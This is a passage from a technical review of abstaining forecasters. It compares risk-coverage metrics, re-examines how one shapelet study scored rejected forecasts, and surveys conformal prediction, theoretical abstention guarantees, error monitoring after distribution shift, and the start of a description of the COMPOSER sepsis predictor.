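| AUCO (lower is better) | 0.67 | 1.12 | 0 | 2.80 |
| ErrDrop at 10% coverage (higher is better) | 1.67 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 2.75 |

AURC, AUCO and ErrDrop rank A above B, while AUGRC rates the two scores as equal. The metrics' results differ because of B's one confident mistake. The forecast that a score ranks as most confident stays in the average at every coverage, and at low coverage the average includes few others. In AURC, the last forecast to be rejected has 4.5 times the weight of the fifth to be rejected. With 1,000 forecasts, it would have about 11 times the weight of the middle one. In AUGRC, the ratio is 2 in both cases.

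Traub and colleagues think AURC puts too much weight on confident failures. In one of their tests on small photographs, one system did better on AURC than another despite being less accurate and worse at ranking its own errors, because the other system had a few very confident failures. The photographs behind those failures were ambiguous or mislabeled. Across six image datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. Traub and colleagues warn that the problem may grow when errors vary in size, as forecast errors do. If a window is correctly scored as easy but its recorded outcome includes a faulty sensor reading, that one reading could decide a comparison by AURC.

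For some users, though, a confident failure really is the worst kind, and AURC's weighting may suit them better.

AURC and AUGRC both improve when the forecaster gets more accurate, even if the ranking is unchanged. AUCO subtracts the oracle's contribution but still depends on the size of the errors, so doubling all ten errors above would double it. Dividing by the AUCO of random rejection removes this dependence. The result is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B, where 0 matches the oracle and 1 matches random rejection. Hu and colleagues report results on a similar scale. ErrDrop is the noisiest of the four measures because it uses only the point with the fewest forecasts left.

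A user who knows c, the penalty for abstaining, doesn't need an area at all. The average cost from the squared-error rule is

average cost = generalised risk + c · (1 − coverage)

With a penalty of c = 10, B's lowest cost is 3.0 + 10 × 0.1 = 4.0, the same as the oracle's, while A's is 4.2. With c = 4, A's lowest cost is 2.9 and B's is 3.0. Which score is better therefore depends on the penalty. B is better for a user who would never reject more than a tenth of the forecasts, even though its AURC is worse.

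### When rejected forecasts count as zero error

Generalised risk falls even when forecasts are rejected at random, because a rejected forecast adds no error to the total but still counts in the denominator. At 80% coverage, random rejection lowers it by 20%. Anyone who reads it as the average error of the issued forecasts will therefore wrongly conclude that those forecasts have become more accurate.

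This appears to have happened in the shapelet study by Tomar and colleagues. They used Tiny Time Mixers, a small foundation model, with context windows of 512 steps and horizons of 96. Their method looks for patterns that preceded bad forecasts in the past:

1. The model forecasts a validation period, and the method keeps the windows whose error is more than two standard deviations above the average.
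2. An algorithm learns a small set of short patterns, the shapelets, from these windows. It represents each window as a weighted sum of a few patterns, each of which can slide to any position in the window.
3. For each test window, the method measures the distance to the shapelets after rescaling both to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that only shape matters.
4. It discards the forecasts for the windows closest to a shapelet, up to a share that the user sets, here 20%.

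The approach works like a novelty detector in reverse, rejecting windows that are too similar to something seen before. Its appeal is that the matching pattern shows the user why the system withheld a forecast.

Tomar and colleagues report that this lowered mean squared error by an average of 22.17% for the model without fine-tuning. But their baseline, which discards 20% of forecasts at random, lowered it by an average of 20.2%. Random rejection should leave the average error of the remaining forecasts about the same. The paper describes setting the error of each discarded forecast to 0. If the reported mean squared errors include those zeros, they are generalised risks, and dividing them by 0.8 gives the selective risk.

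The last two columns of the table include this correction. They are calculated from the paper's figures rather than taken directly from it, assuming that the average covers all test windows.

| Dataset | No rejection | Random, as reported | Shapelets, as reported | Shapelets, divided by 0.8 | Change from no rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.0524 | 0.0418 | 0.0439 | 0.0549 | +4.7% |
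| ETTh2 | 0.1306 | 0.1038 | 0.1002 | 0.1253 | −4.1% |
| ETTm1 | 0.0275 | 0.0220 | 0.0221 | 0.0276 | +0.5% |
| ETTm2 | 0.0765 | 0.0615 | 0.0644 | 0.0805 | +5.2% |
| Exchange Rate | 0.0790 | 0.0626 | 0.0492 | 0.0615 | −22.2% |
| Traffic | 0.1766 | 0.1412 | 0.1407 | 0.1759 | −0.4% |

The average gain is 2.7% instead of 22.17%, and it comes almost entirely from the Exchange Rate dataset. On the other five datasets, error rose by an average of 1.2%. On ETTh1 and ETTm2, the forecasts the method discarded were better than the ones it kept.

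The assumption has good support. In 11 of the 12 random baselines, with and without fine-tuning, the reported error fell by 19.6% to 20.8%. In the exception, ETTm1 with fine-tuning, it fell by 16.3%. Comparing the shapelet errors directly with the random ones avoids the assumption, because both should have the same denominator. On this comparison the average gain is 2.5%.

The same correction changes the results at other rejection rates. Tomar and colleagues found that error fell steadily on every dataset as they discarded more of the fine-tuned model's forecasts, from 10% to 50%. When discarded forecasts count as zero error, the average falls whichever forecasts are discarded, because each further rejection replaces an error with a zero. On ETTh1, the reported error fell from 0.0512 with no rejection to 0.0312 with half the forecasts discarded. Dividing 0.0312 by 0.5, the share of forecasts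 kept, gives 0.0624, which is 22% higher than the error with no rejection. On Exchange Rate, however, the corrected error falls by 37% at a rejection rate of 40%.

A smaller concern is how Tomar and colleagues chose the threshold of two standard deviations. They tried five thresholds on two datasets, and this one gave the lowest error on both. The errors in that comparison match the test results for the fine-tuned model, so if they used the comparison to choose the threshold, the gains are somewhat too high. On ETTh2, the corrected gain with fine-tuning is 4.9% at this threshold and only 0.3% at 1.5 standard deviations.

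### The Shifts benchmark and error-retention curves

Counting rejected forecasts as zero error is legitimate if the reader knows. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) did so deliberately in *Shifts*, one of the first large benchmarks to test uncertainty estimates under real distribution shift. Its data came from the technology company Yandex and covered weather prediction, translation and vehicle motion.

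In the vehicle task, a model takes five seconds of traffic around a self-driving car as input and predicts where a vehicle will go over the next five. The training scenes are from Moscow in dry weather. The test set mixes similar scenes with shifted ones, which include rain, snow and two new cities, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

Until then, most researchers had judged uncertainty estimates under shift by whether they could separate shifted inputs from familiar ones. But a model can still forecast well on an unfamiliar input, so Malinin and colleagues wanted to judge the estimates by how well they tracked the error on each prediction.

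Their error-retention curve replaces predictions with the true outcome, one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and averages the error over the whole test set. It describes a system in which a perfect human takes over the difficult cases. A replaced prediction has no error, so this is the same as the generalised-risk curve, as Traub and colleagues note. Under random replacement, the curve is a straight line down to zero and the area under it is half the average error, so comparing any published retention area with that value is a quick test.

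The first rows of the next table are baselines from 2021. Each uses an ensemble of five networks and estimates uncertainty from the networks' confidence in their predictions. The other rows come from *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023). Errors are average distances between predicted and actual positions, weighted by the model's confidence in each predicted path.

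| Forecaster and rejection score | Average error | Retention area | Area if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 ensemble, behavioural cloning | 1.082 | 0.258 | 0.541 |
| 2021 ensemble, deep imitative model | 1.490 | 0.411 | 0.745 |
| 2023 model, learned error predictor | 1.072 | 0.232 | 0.536 |
| 2023 model, novelty score | 1.072 | 0.440 | 0.536 |
| 2023 model, oracle | 1.072 | 0.190 | 0.536 |

Wiederer and colleagues describe their curve as the average error over the remaining scenes only. Under that definition, random rejection would have given an area of 1.072, equal to the average error over all scenes. They report 0.536, exactly half, which fits a curve that replaces rejected forecasts with the truth and so counts their error as zero.

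The learned error predictor, a small network that estimates the forecaster's error from its internal features, achieved 88% of the possible reduction in area. The novelty score, which measures how improbable those features are under a distribution fitted to the training scenes, achieved 28%. Yet the novelty score was better at detecting shift, with an AUROC of 0.568 against the error predictor's 0.523, although both are close to chance.

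The model's average error was 1.072 on all scenes and 1.031 on familiar ones, so even a detector that rejected every shifted scene and nothing else would have lowered the error of the issued forecasts by only 4%.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) later raised the AUROC for shift detection on this dataset from 0.568 to 0.710. Its method trains a second network to predict the later half of each observed path from the earlier half. The later half is already known when the forecast is made, so the system can compute the loss immediately. The shift score is the size of that loss's gradient, which is roughly how strongly the network's features would have to change to fit the path.

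De Vita and colleagues don't report the error on retained forecasts, so whether this would make a better rejector is unknown. It may not, because the loss itself, which measures how hard the recent past was to predict, had an AUROC of only 0.51. By that measure, the shifted scenes were apparently no harder than the familiar ones. On another dataset, where they removed certain manoeuvres from the training data, the unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones. An AUROC above 0.7 there presumably required reversing the score, and someone deploying the system wouldn't know in advance whether to reverse it.

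A retention area can also improve when the rejector does not. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the second-place entry in a competition on the vehicle task. The competition ranked entries by the retention area for a likelihood-based error, which was 2.62 for this entry and 10.57 for the best baseline. But the entry's average error was also far lower, 15.6 against 65.2. Dividing each area by the average error gives 0.168 for the entry and 0.162 for the baseline, where random rejection would give 0.5. Almost all of the gain therefore seems to come from better forecasts, though the comparison is rough because the two models' errors may be spread differently.

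In the weather task, single models predicted temperature with a root-mean-square error of 2.16 °C on the test set, so random replacement would give a retention area of about 2.16²/2 = 2.33. The reported area was 2.32, so the models' predicted variance was hardly better than chance at identifying large errors. An ensemble of ten such models had an error of 2.00 °C. Random replacement would give it an area of 2.00, but its actual area was 1.34. Combining the models improved the forecasts slightly and their ranking by uncertainty a great deal, but the areas alone would not show how much each improved.

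Malinin and colleagues recognised that the retention area can depend more on accuracy than on uncertainty, so they added a second curve. A forecast counts as acceptable if its error is small enough, for example within one degree, and the curve shows the F1 score at each threshold for issuing a forecast. The F1 score balances the share of issued forecasts that are acceptable against the share of acceptable forecasts that are issued. Traub and colleagues object that the area under the F1 curve can get worse as a model becomes more accurate.

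### Series with large values

When a test set contains several series, the series with the largest values can determine the whole result. Suppose a forecaster covers a city and a village equally often, with typical errors of 50 megawatts for the city and 1 megawatt for the village. The mean squared error is then (2,500 + 1)/2 = 1,250.5. A rejector that always withholds the city's forecasts has a selective risk of 1 at 50% coverage, which matches the oracle. Yet it does not distinguish the city's difficult forecasts from its easy ones, and users in the city never get a forecast.

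Relative errors reduce the problem but can create the opposite one, because they become huge for a series that is often close to zero. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) argues that measures for selective classifiers should work with different losses, since plain accuracy often misleads when some classes are rare. For forecasts, the simplest precaution is to draw a separate curve for each series and check whether the rejector beats random rejection within it. Inácio and colleagues train on ranks within each series for a related reason, though they measure final errors across all series together.

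### Overlapping windows

Overlap affects the measured errors as well as the inputs. With a horizon of 96 hours, forecasts made an hour apart share 95 target hours, so their errors are nearly the same. A standard error calculated as if a year's 8,760 hourly forecasts were independent could be too small by a factor of almost √96, or about 10. At 10% coverage, the 876 issued forecasts might all come from a few quiet weeks.

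For example, the Exchange Rate result in the shapelet study was probably measured on few separate horizons. The whole series has 7,588 days, enough for 79 non-overlapping horizons of 96 days. If a fifth of it was test data, a common choice, the test period held about 15. Tomar and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds, but all three used the same test period, so agreement between the runs is weak evidence of how the method would do in a different period.

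The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and recomputes the measure on each. Traub and colleagues resampled individual images 500 times, which is reasonable when the images are unrelated. When windows overlap, researchers have to resample either whole series, as Inácio and colleagues did, or blocks of time longer than a window and its horizon combined.

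### Rejecting a hard period

If the average squared error in a test year is 9 in December and 1 in every other month, the average for the year is 20/12, or about 1.67. A rejector that abstains for all of December and no other month lowers it to 1, a 40% reduction at 92% coverage.

This could reflect skill at recognising difficult conditions. But a score that rose in December for an unrelated reason, such as a slow drift in the level of the series, would perform just as well, and one bad month is too little evidence to tell the two apart. Tomar and colleagues link the discarded windows on Exchange Rate to error peaks in 2016, so the gain there may depend on one or two episodes.

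A test over many years would include more than one hard period. Plotting a separate curve for each month would show whether the rejector can also distinguish good forecasts from bad ones within a month. A simple rule, such as abstaining whenever recent errors have been large, is a harder baseline to beat than random rejection because it will also find most periods that stay difficult for weeks.

The benefit of abstaining also depends on the user's fallback. If the fallback's error in December is also 9, abstaining that month leaves the combined error at 1.67, although the selective risk falls to 1. A retention curve would show an even larger gain, because it is calculated as if the fallback were always right. Where records of the fallback's forecasts exist, evaluators can substitute them for the rejected forecasts and average the error over the whole year.

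## Does a rejection threshold still hold after the data have shifted?

A risk–coverage curve shows how every possible threshold would have performed on past data, but a deployed system applies one threshold to new windows. To reject 10% of forecasts, the designer usually sets it at the 90th percentile of the scores on calibration data, which are past windows kept out of training.

### Two ways for a threshold to fail

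If the calibration scores follow a standard normal distribution, a rejection threshold set at their 90th percentile is 1.28. The next table shows how many forecasts this threshold rejects when the scores change.

| Change in the scores | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| All fall by 1 | 1% |
| None | 10% |
| Spread doubles, same average | 26% |
| All rise by 1 | 39% |

Rejecting 39% may be correct if the scores rose because the windows became harder to forecast, since a user with a fixed penalty for abstaining then wants more rejections. If the scores rose because a new sensor reads slightly high, the extra rejections are unnecessary. A fall in scores is more dangerous, because the system then issues almost every forecast, and variance estimates can fall on unfamiliar windows just when errors grow.

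The designer can see a change in the rejection rate without waiting for outcomes. Recomputing the percentile on recent windows brings the rate back to 10%. If the scores have risen by 1, the new threshold would be 2.28. But this fixes only the rate, and the system may now issue forecasts it was right to withhold.

A threshold can also fail when the scores stay the same but the error that corresponds to each score changes. Suppose the score is the estimated squared error and the penalty for abstaining, c, is 9, so the threshold is 9. The estimates are accurate on the calibration data, but a later shift doubles the true error at every score. A window with a score of 6 now has an expected error of 12, yet the system still issues a forecast. The correct threshold is now 4.5. As in the two-worlds example, the windows contain no sign of the change, so the rejection rate stays the same.

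### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses errors on calibration data to give a guarantee about the next forecast. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the standard version of conformal inference. With 99 calibration forecasts, for example, the next absolute error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the errors are exchangeable. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. If that calibration error is 6, the interval from 6 below the forecast to 6 above it has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. This holds however bad the forecaster is, because larger calibration errors produce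 wider intervals.

All these intervals have the same width, so width can't be used as a rejection score. Another version starts from the model's own 5% and 95% quantiles and moves both by the same distance, outwards if the original intervals missed too often and inwards if they missed too rarely. This changes every width by the same amount, so a system with a fixed rejection rate would still reject the same forecasts.

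The ranking argument also gives a novelty test. The designer computes a novelty score, such as Mahalanobis distance, for n calibration windows and for the new window. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives this formula for testing possible outcomes, and it works the same way for novelty scores. The system rejects the window if p is at most α, the false rejection rate the user allows. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, it rejects when no more than nine calibration scores equal or exceed the new one. If the new window is exchangeable with the calibration windows, the system rejects it at most 10% of the time, whatever the novelty score measures.

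The 10% false rejection rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For a single set of 99 windows, the actual rate typically differs from 10% by 3 percentage points, or by 1 point for a set of 999. The test also doesn't limit how many novel windows the system accepts. A system using random scores would meet the same guarantee but accept 90% of them.

### Windows that are not exchangeable

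The order of the data matters in a time series. *conformalForecast* (2026), which introduces a software package for conformal forecasting, calls time series a fundamental challenge for the method.

A novelty score might depend on the weather, which hardly changes within a week but varies at random from week to week. If all 99 calibration windows come from one week, their scores are nearly equal. A window from another week then has an even chance of scoring above all of them, so the test rejects half of the familiar windows instead of a tenth. If the 99 windows are spread evenly over nine weeks, the new week has the highest score one time in ten, and the false rejection rate returns to 10%, although the test still rejects all of a week's windows together.

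Spreading out the calibration windows doesn't help if the series has a trend or the season has changed. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) applied conformal prediction to a neural network's quantiles for day-ahead prices in Singapore. The intervals were meant to contain 90% of outcomes, but they contained between 90.48% and 99.11%, depending on the season. Intervals that contain 99% of outcomes are far wider than they should be, so a system that compares their width with a fixed penalty would withhold forecasts that were good enough to issue.

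### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès drop exchangeability and instead correct the intervals after each outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), has a target miss rate α and a working miss rate αₜ, which determines the quantile of past errors that sets the next interval. After each outcome it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values in their experiments, each hit raises the working rate by 0.0005 and slightly narrows the next interval. Each miss lowers the rate by 0.0045, enough to offset nine hits, and widens the next interval.

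The guarantee follows from the limits on αₜ. When αₜ drops below 0, the interval becomes infinite and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. When it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Since αₜ can't drift away, hits and misses have to balance in the long run:

|share of misses in T forecasts − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This bound holds for every possible sequence of data. With the settings above and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target, and after 18,100, or almost 50 years of daily forecasts, it is within 1 point. ACI usually does much better than this worst-case bound.

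Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI) on stock market volatility, with a model refitted each day on the previous 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four on which fixed conformal intervals clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the fixed intervals missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, the hit rate on all four stocks stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. However, they averaged the hit rate over 500 trading days, so 20 misses in a row would change it by only 4 percentage points.

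A larger step size makes ACI react faster to a shift but also makes the interval widths vary more. The long-run guarantee doesn't rule out useless intervals, since a method that gave nine infinite intervals and one empty one in every ten would meet a 90% target exactly. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) tests DtACI, a successor of ACI that tunes its own step size, on electricity demand in New South Wales. DtACI had a hit rate of 93.9% and a median width of 0.53, but its average width was infinite.

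Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) can produce an infinite interval, which is in effect an abstention. It does this because recent intervals missed the true value, not because the current window is unusual or hard to forecast. ACI therefore can't replace a rejection score computed from the current window.

### Why accepted forecasts can miss more often

A system that issues only its narrow intervals can miss more often than its target rate, even if the intervals are valid overall. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) explains this for a classifier with two categories. Its conformal output is a set that contains the true category 90% of the time, and it abstains unless the set has exactly one member. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain both categories and 400 contain one. A set with both can't be wrong, so all 100 errors fall on the other 400, and the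 error rate among the issued answers is 25%.

Forecast intervals behave similarly if the wide ones are too wide and the narrow ones too narrow:

| Intervals | Number | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide (withheld) | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Narrow (issued) | 600 | 92 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

For a series of electricity prices, Humbert and colleagues reported an interval only if the previous price was below a set value. A version of ACI that updated after every outcome had a miss rate well above the 10% target on the reported intervals.

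### Calibrating on the accepted forecasts

One remedy is to calibrate only on past windows that the rejection rule would accept. This works when the data are exchangeable and the rule never changes, such as a fixed threshold on a novelty score.

A rejection threshold can fail if it depends on earlier decisions. For example, a weather office that can review only twenty withheld forecasts a day might raise its threshold as the day's rejections add up. Because only the earlier windows helped set the current threshold, swapping the current window with an earlier one could change that threshold, so the two are no longer exchangeable. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025) shows that several calibration methods fail for this reason, including one whose inventors had claimed a guarantee.

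The EXPRESS method calibrates only on earlier windows that would have received the same decision as the current window at every past step. This restores the guarantee but can leave almost no calibration data. In a simulation with 30 earlier data points and a target miss rate of 40%, EXPRESS met the target, but 17.71% of its intervals were infinite. In a longer simulation, the share of infinite intervals kept growing. Matching only the most recent decisions greatly reduced the problem.

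Zheng and Jin allow any rule for deciding when to issue a forecast, including one that depends on past outcomes. Their method shuffles the whole record many times, keeps the orderings under which the system would still have issued the current forecast, and calibrates on those. It gave infinite intervals less often than EXPRESS on drug-discovery data.

Both methods still need the underlying data to be exchangeable. This assumption fits poorly with a rule that abstains after a run of large errors, because such a rule makes sense only if recent errors are more informative than old ones, and in exchangeable data they are not.

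Humbert and colleagues avoid the assumption by adapting ACI. Their method, OnlineSCI, has a threshold q that controls the interval width, and updates it only after issued forecasts:

q ← q + γⱼ(err − α)

The step size γⱼ shrinks as j, the number of issued forecasts, grows. For any sequence of data, after N issued forecasts,

miss rate on issued forecasts ≤ α + (B + γ₁) / (N · γ_N)

where B is the largest value that the error score can take. They suggest steps proportional to j^(−3/4) by default. With B = 1 and γ₁ = 1, the second term is 2/N^(1/4), which is still 0.2 after 10,000 issued forecasts. A system with a target of 10% could therefore miss 30% of the time without violating the guarantee. Sale and Ramdas note that ordinary ACI, with its fixed step size, can also run on the issued forecasts alone. Its bound after 10,000 of them is within 2 points of the target.

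When the data are stable, shrinking the steps makes the threshold converge, and the miss probability of each forecast, not just the average, approaches the target. Humbert and colleagues prove this for independent data and for a stationary autoregressive series, where each value is a weighted sum of the previous ones plus normally distributed noise. After a shift, however, small steps slow the recovery. By the 10,000th issued forecast, a miss raises q by only 0.0009.

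OnlineSCI can also issue only intervals below a maximum width, which is a natural rule for an abstaining forecaster, but this makes some miss rates impossible to reach. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of at least 2, and the user accepts at most 3 units either side of the forecast, intervals of that width miss at least 13.4% of outcomes even on the calmest windows, so abstaining more often cannot bring the miss rate down to 10%.

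The maximum-width rule can also stop the system from ever issuing another forecast. A run of misses may raise q so far that every interval is too wide to issue, and q is updated only when a forecast is issued, so it never comes back down. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method that has a guarantee for arbitrary data and still gives informative intervals runs some risk of this. They recommend restarting the system with settings tuned on all the data collected so far.

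### Guarantees for arbitrary new inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies what two-category classifiers can achieve by abstaining when the test inputs may be completely different from the training inputs. The learner receives n labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs from any source, and has to decide which test inputs to reject. The same fixed function determines the correct label for each input in both training and testing.

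The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with the first on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the region where the two disagree and repeats the search. Suppose the task is to predict from the temperature whether demand will exceed a limit, and no training day was above 30 °C. Two classifiers can agree on every training day and give opposite answers at 40 °C. When many test days are that hot, Rejectron rejects them.

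The unlabelled test inputs are essential because only they show whether an opponent has repeated a rare input. A classifier that errs on one such input has a tiny error rate in training, but an opponent can repeat that input a thousand times in the test batch.

With high probability, the method keeps the following sum small:

error rate on test inputs + rejection rate on inputs like the training data

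The sum is roughly √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, it is about 1%. The error rate is the share of all test inputs that the system answered wrongly. The share of test inputs rejected has no fixed limit, because the system may have to reject all of them if they are all unlike the training data.

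Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give abstention a fixed price c instead. They choose the rejections that minimise the worst loss over all functions consistent with the training data. For classification, the expected loss is at most

c · (distance between training and test inputs) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 10% of new inputs fall where there are no training inputs and the rest follow the old distribution, the distance is 0.1. With c = 0.2, d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.02 + 0.004 = 0.024. The first term is the loss a system would incur if it knew exactly which inputs were new and rejected those.

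A similar bound holds for linear regression with squared error, where the second term shrinks like log n/√n. The loss in this bound is the squared distance from the conditional mean, not from the outcome. The guarantee therefore covers novel inputs but not ambiguous futures, since a forecast of "no change" in the week before the patent ruling would count as perfect.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

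A forecaster usually has to decide on each window before it sees the next. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) let an opponent insert any number of arbitrary inputs into a stream of independent "clean" ones. The system learns the true label after every round. It is penalized for wrong answers on any input and for abstaining on clean inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones.

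A simple case shows why this can work. A pump fails above some unknown temperature, and a system must predict each day whether the pump will fail. The system tracks the highest temperature at which the pump has run and the lowest at which it has failed. It abstains when the day's temperature falls in the gap between them and answers otherwise, so it never makes a mistake. After n clean days, a new clean temperature falls in the gap only if it is one of the two closest to the limit, one on each side, among all n + 1. By the ranking argument, the probability of this is at most 2/(n + 1). Over 10,000 clean days, the system therefore abstains at most about 19 times on average. Inserted temperatures can only narrow the gap. If the system could not abstain, an opponent could keep choosing temperatures inside the gap and force any number of mistakes.

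For more complex problems, Goel and colleagues also let the system answer in uncertain regions when a mistake would provide a lot of information. If the distribution of the clean inputs is known, the system's total error over T rounds grows like d² log T, no matter how many inputs the opponent inserts. If the distribution is unknown, they have a method for families with a VC dimension of 1 and for one family of rectangles, and its total error grows like √(T log T). *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) continues this work and also considers censored feedback.

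### Choosing when to forecast an arbitrary sequence

All these results assume that the same input keeps leading to the same outcome, at least on average. In *A Theory of Selective Prediction*, Qiao and Valiant (2019) dropped this assumption and studied a game that Drucker introduced in 2013. Someone fixes a sequence of n numbers between 0 and 1 and reveals them one at a time. Before the sequence ends, the forecaster must make exactly one prediction of the average of the next m numbers, choosing both m and when to predict. Qiao and Valiant proved that the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/log n.

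Any accuracy is possible if the sequence is long enough. A sequence of n = 2^k numbers between 0 and 1 can be split into halves, the halves into quarters, and so on, which gives k levels of splits. The forecaster picks a level at random, then a random split at that level, and predicts that the right block will have the same average as the left. If L and R are the two averages, the variance of the whole sequence is the sum, over all levels, of the average of (L − R)²/4 at each level. This variance is at most 1/4, so the average squared errors of the k levels add up to at most 1, and the expected squared error at a random level is at most 1/k.

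For 1,024 numbers, k is 10 and the bound on squared error is 0.1, so the prediction is typically off by about 0.3. Always predicting 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 2^100 numbers, and Qiao and Valiant proved that no method's error can shrink at a faster rate. The bound holds only if the sequence doesn't depend on the forecaster's choices.

*Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (2025) studies a setting where the forecaster may predict only at certain times. This is more realistic than letting it make its one forecast at a randomly chosen moment. An electricity company, for example, can't wait for a random moment because it might need its forecast every morning.

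### How far does forecasting meet these assumptions?

| Guarantee for | Inputs in use | Relation of input to outcome | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A batch of new inputs | Arbitrary | Unchanged | Unlabelled inputs from the new source |
| A stream with inserted inputs | Independent, plus arbitrary insertions | Unchanged and without noise | True outcome after every round |
| An arbitrary sequence | Arbitrary | No assumption | Free choice of time and averaging period |

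A forecaster collects unlabelled windows as it runs, though not in advance. Kalai and Kanade also cover the case where a single new input is judged alongside other inputs from the same source, so a forecaster could use its recent windows if the shift has already lasted for some time. It also receives the true outcomes once the forecast horizon has passed.

The other assumptions fit forecasting badly, because overlapping windows are not independent and the same window can have many different futures. The relation between window and outcome can also change, and only the result for arbitrary sequences allows for this. The guarantees also require a lot of data for large networks. For a model family with a VC dimension of one million, the second term in Kalai and Kanade's classification bound stays above 1 until there are about 55 million independent training examples, and a bound above 1 guarantees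 nothing. These theorems show that abstention can in principle protect against unfamiliar inputs, but they don't guarantee this protection for any forecaster in use today.

### Monitoring realised errors

In forecasting, unlike in many other prediction tasks, the outcome usually becomes known whether or not the system issued a forecast. The designer can therefore check whether the errors still match the scores for both issued and withheld forecasts. This check detects a mismatch that no test on the input windows can reveal.

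Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore shifts that leave the error about the same, and that checking continuously should not add false alarms. An ordinary test applied to fresh data every day at a 5% significance level gives about 18 false alarms a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence sequences, which are ranges for the average error, updated with every outcome, that contain the true value at every point in time simultaneously with a probability of, say, 95%. The system raises an alarm when the whole range lies above the error the user tolerates.

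Small changes take longer to detect than large ones. If intervals normally miss 10% of outcomes, 50 independent forecasts have 5 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 2. If the miss rate rises to 20%, 50 forecasts have 10 misses on average, but at 40% it takes only 25 forecasts to reach that average. The method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also has a shorter expected delay when the error increases more.

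The delay also depends on which average the monitor tracks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the average error since deployment. If the error averages 1 for the first 1,000 days and 2 after that, the average since deployment takes another 250 days to reach 1.2. An average over recent forecasts would react sooner but be noisier.

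The forecast horizon adds to the delay in detecting a shift. An hourly forecaster with a horizon of 96 hours issues 96 forecasts after a shift before the full error of the first can be measured. Suppose the shift raises the expected squared error from 4 to 25, and the penalty for abstaining is 9. Each forecast then adds 25 − 9 = 16 more to the expected loss than abstaining would. Over 96 forecasts the excess is 1,536, about the penalty for abstaining 171 times. Overlapping forecasts also tend to have correlated errors, so the monitor may need more time still, and a confidence sequence designed for independent errors could give false alarms.

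The monitor can start earlier by using the first steps of each forecast. One hour after the shift, it has a one-hour-ahead error, and after a day it has errors for up to 24 steps. This helps if the shift affects near and distant steps alike, but a change that builds up slowly may barely affect the first day of a forecast and still cause large errors on the fourth.

A short disruption can end before the monitor detects it. If a storm lasts three days and each forecast covers four, the first forecast made during the storm can't be fully scored until the storm is over. A system that then raises its rejection rate would withhold forecasts that are accurate again. It should therefore keep scoring the forecasts it withholds so that it can tell when to resume, although the evidence of recovery arrives with the same delay.

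## What happens when abstaining forecasters are put to use?

Few published accounts describe abstaining forecasters in use. The best-documented case is from hospitals, and weather forecasters have long followed a similar practice under another name.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis predictor that can label a record indeterminate

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but prediction systems tend to raise many false alarms. COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next 4 to 48 hours. It forecasts a yes-or-no event instead of a series of values, but its input is a time series of vital signs and laboratory results. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*,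 describe how it processes each hourly record:

1. It shrinks each measurement according to its age. The weight is 2 − 2/(1 + exp(−α²δ/24)), where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and the network learns a separate α for each variable. With α = 1, a new reading has a weight of 1 and a day-old reading 0.54.
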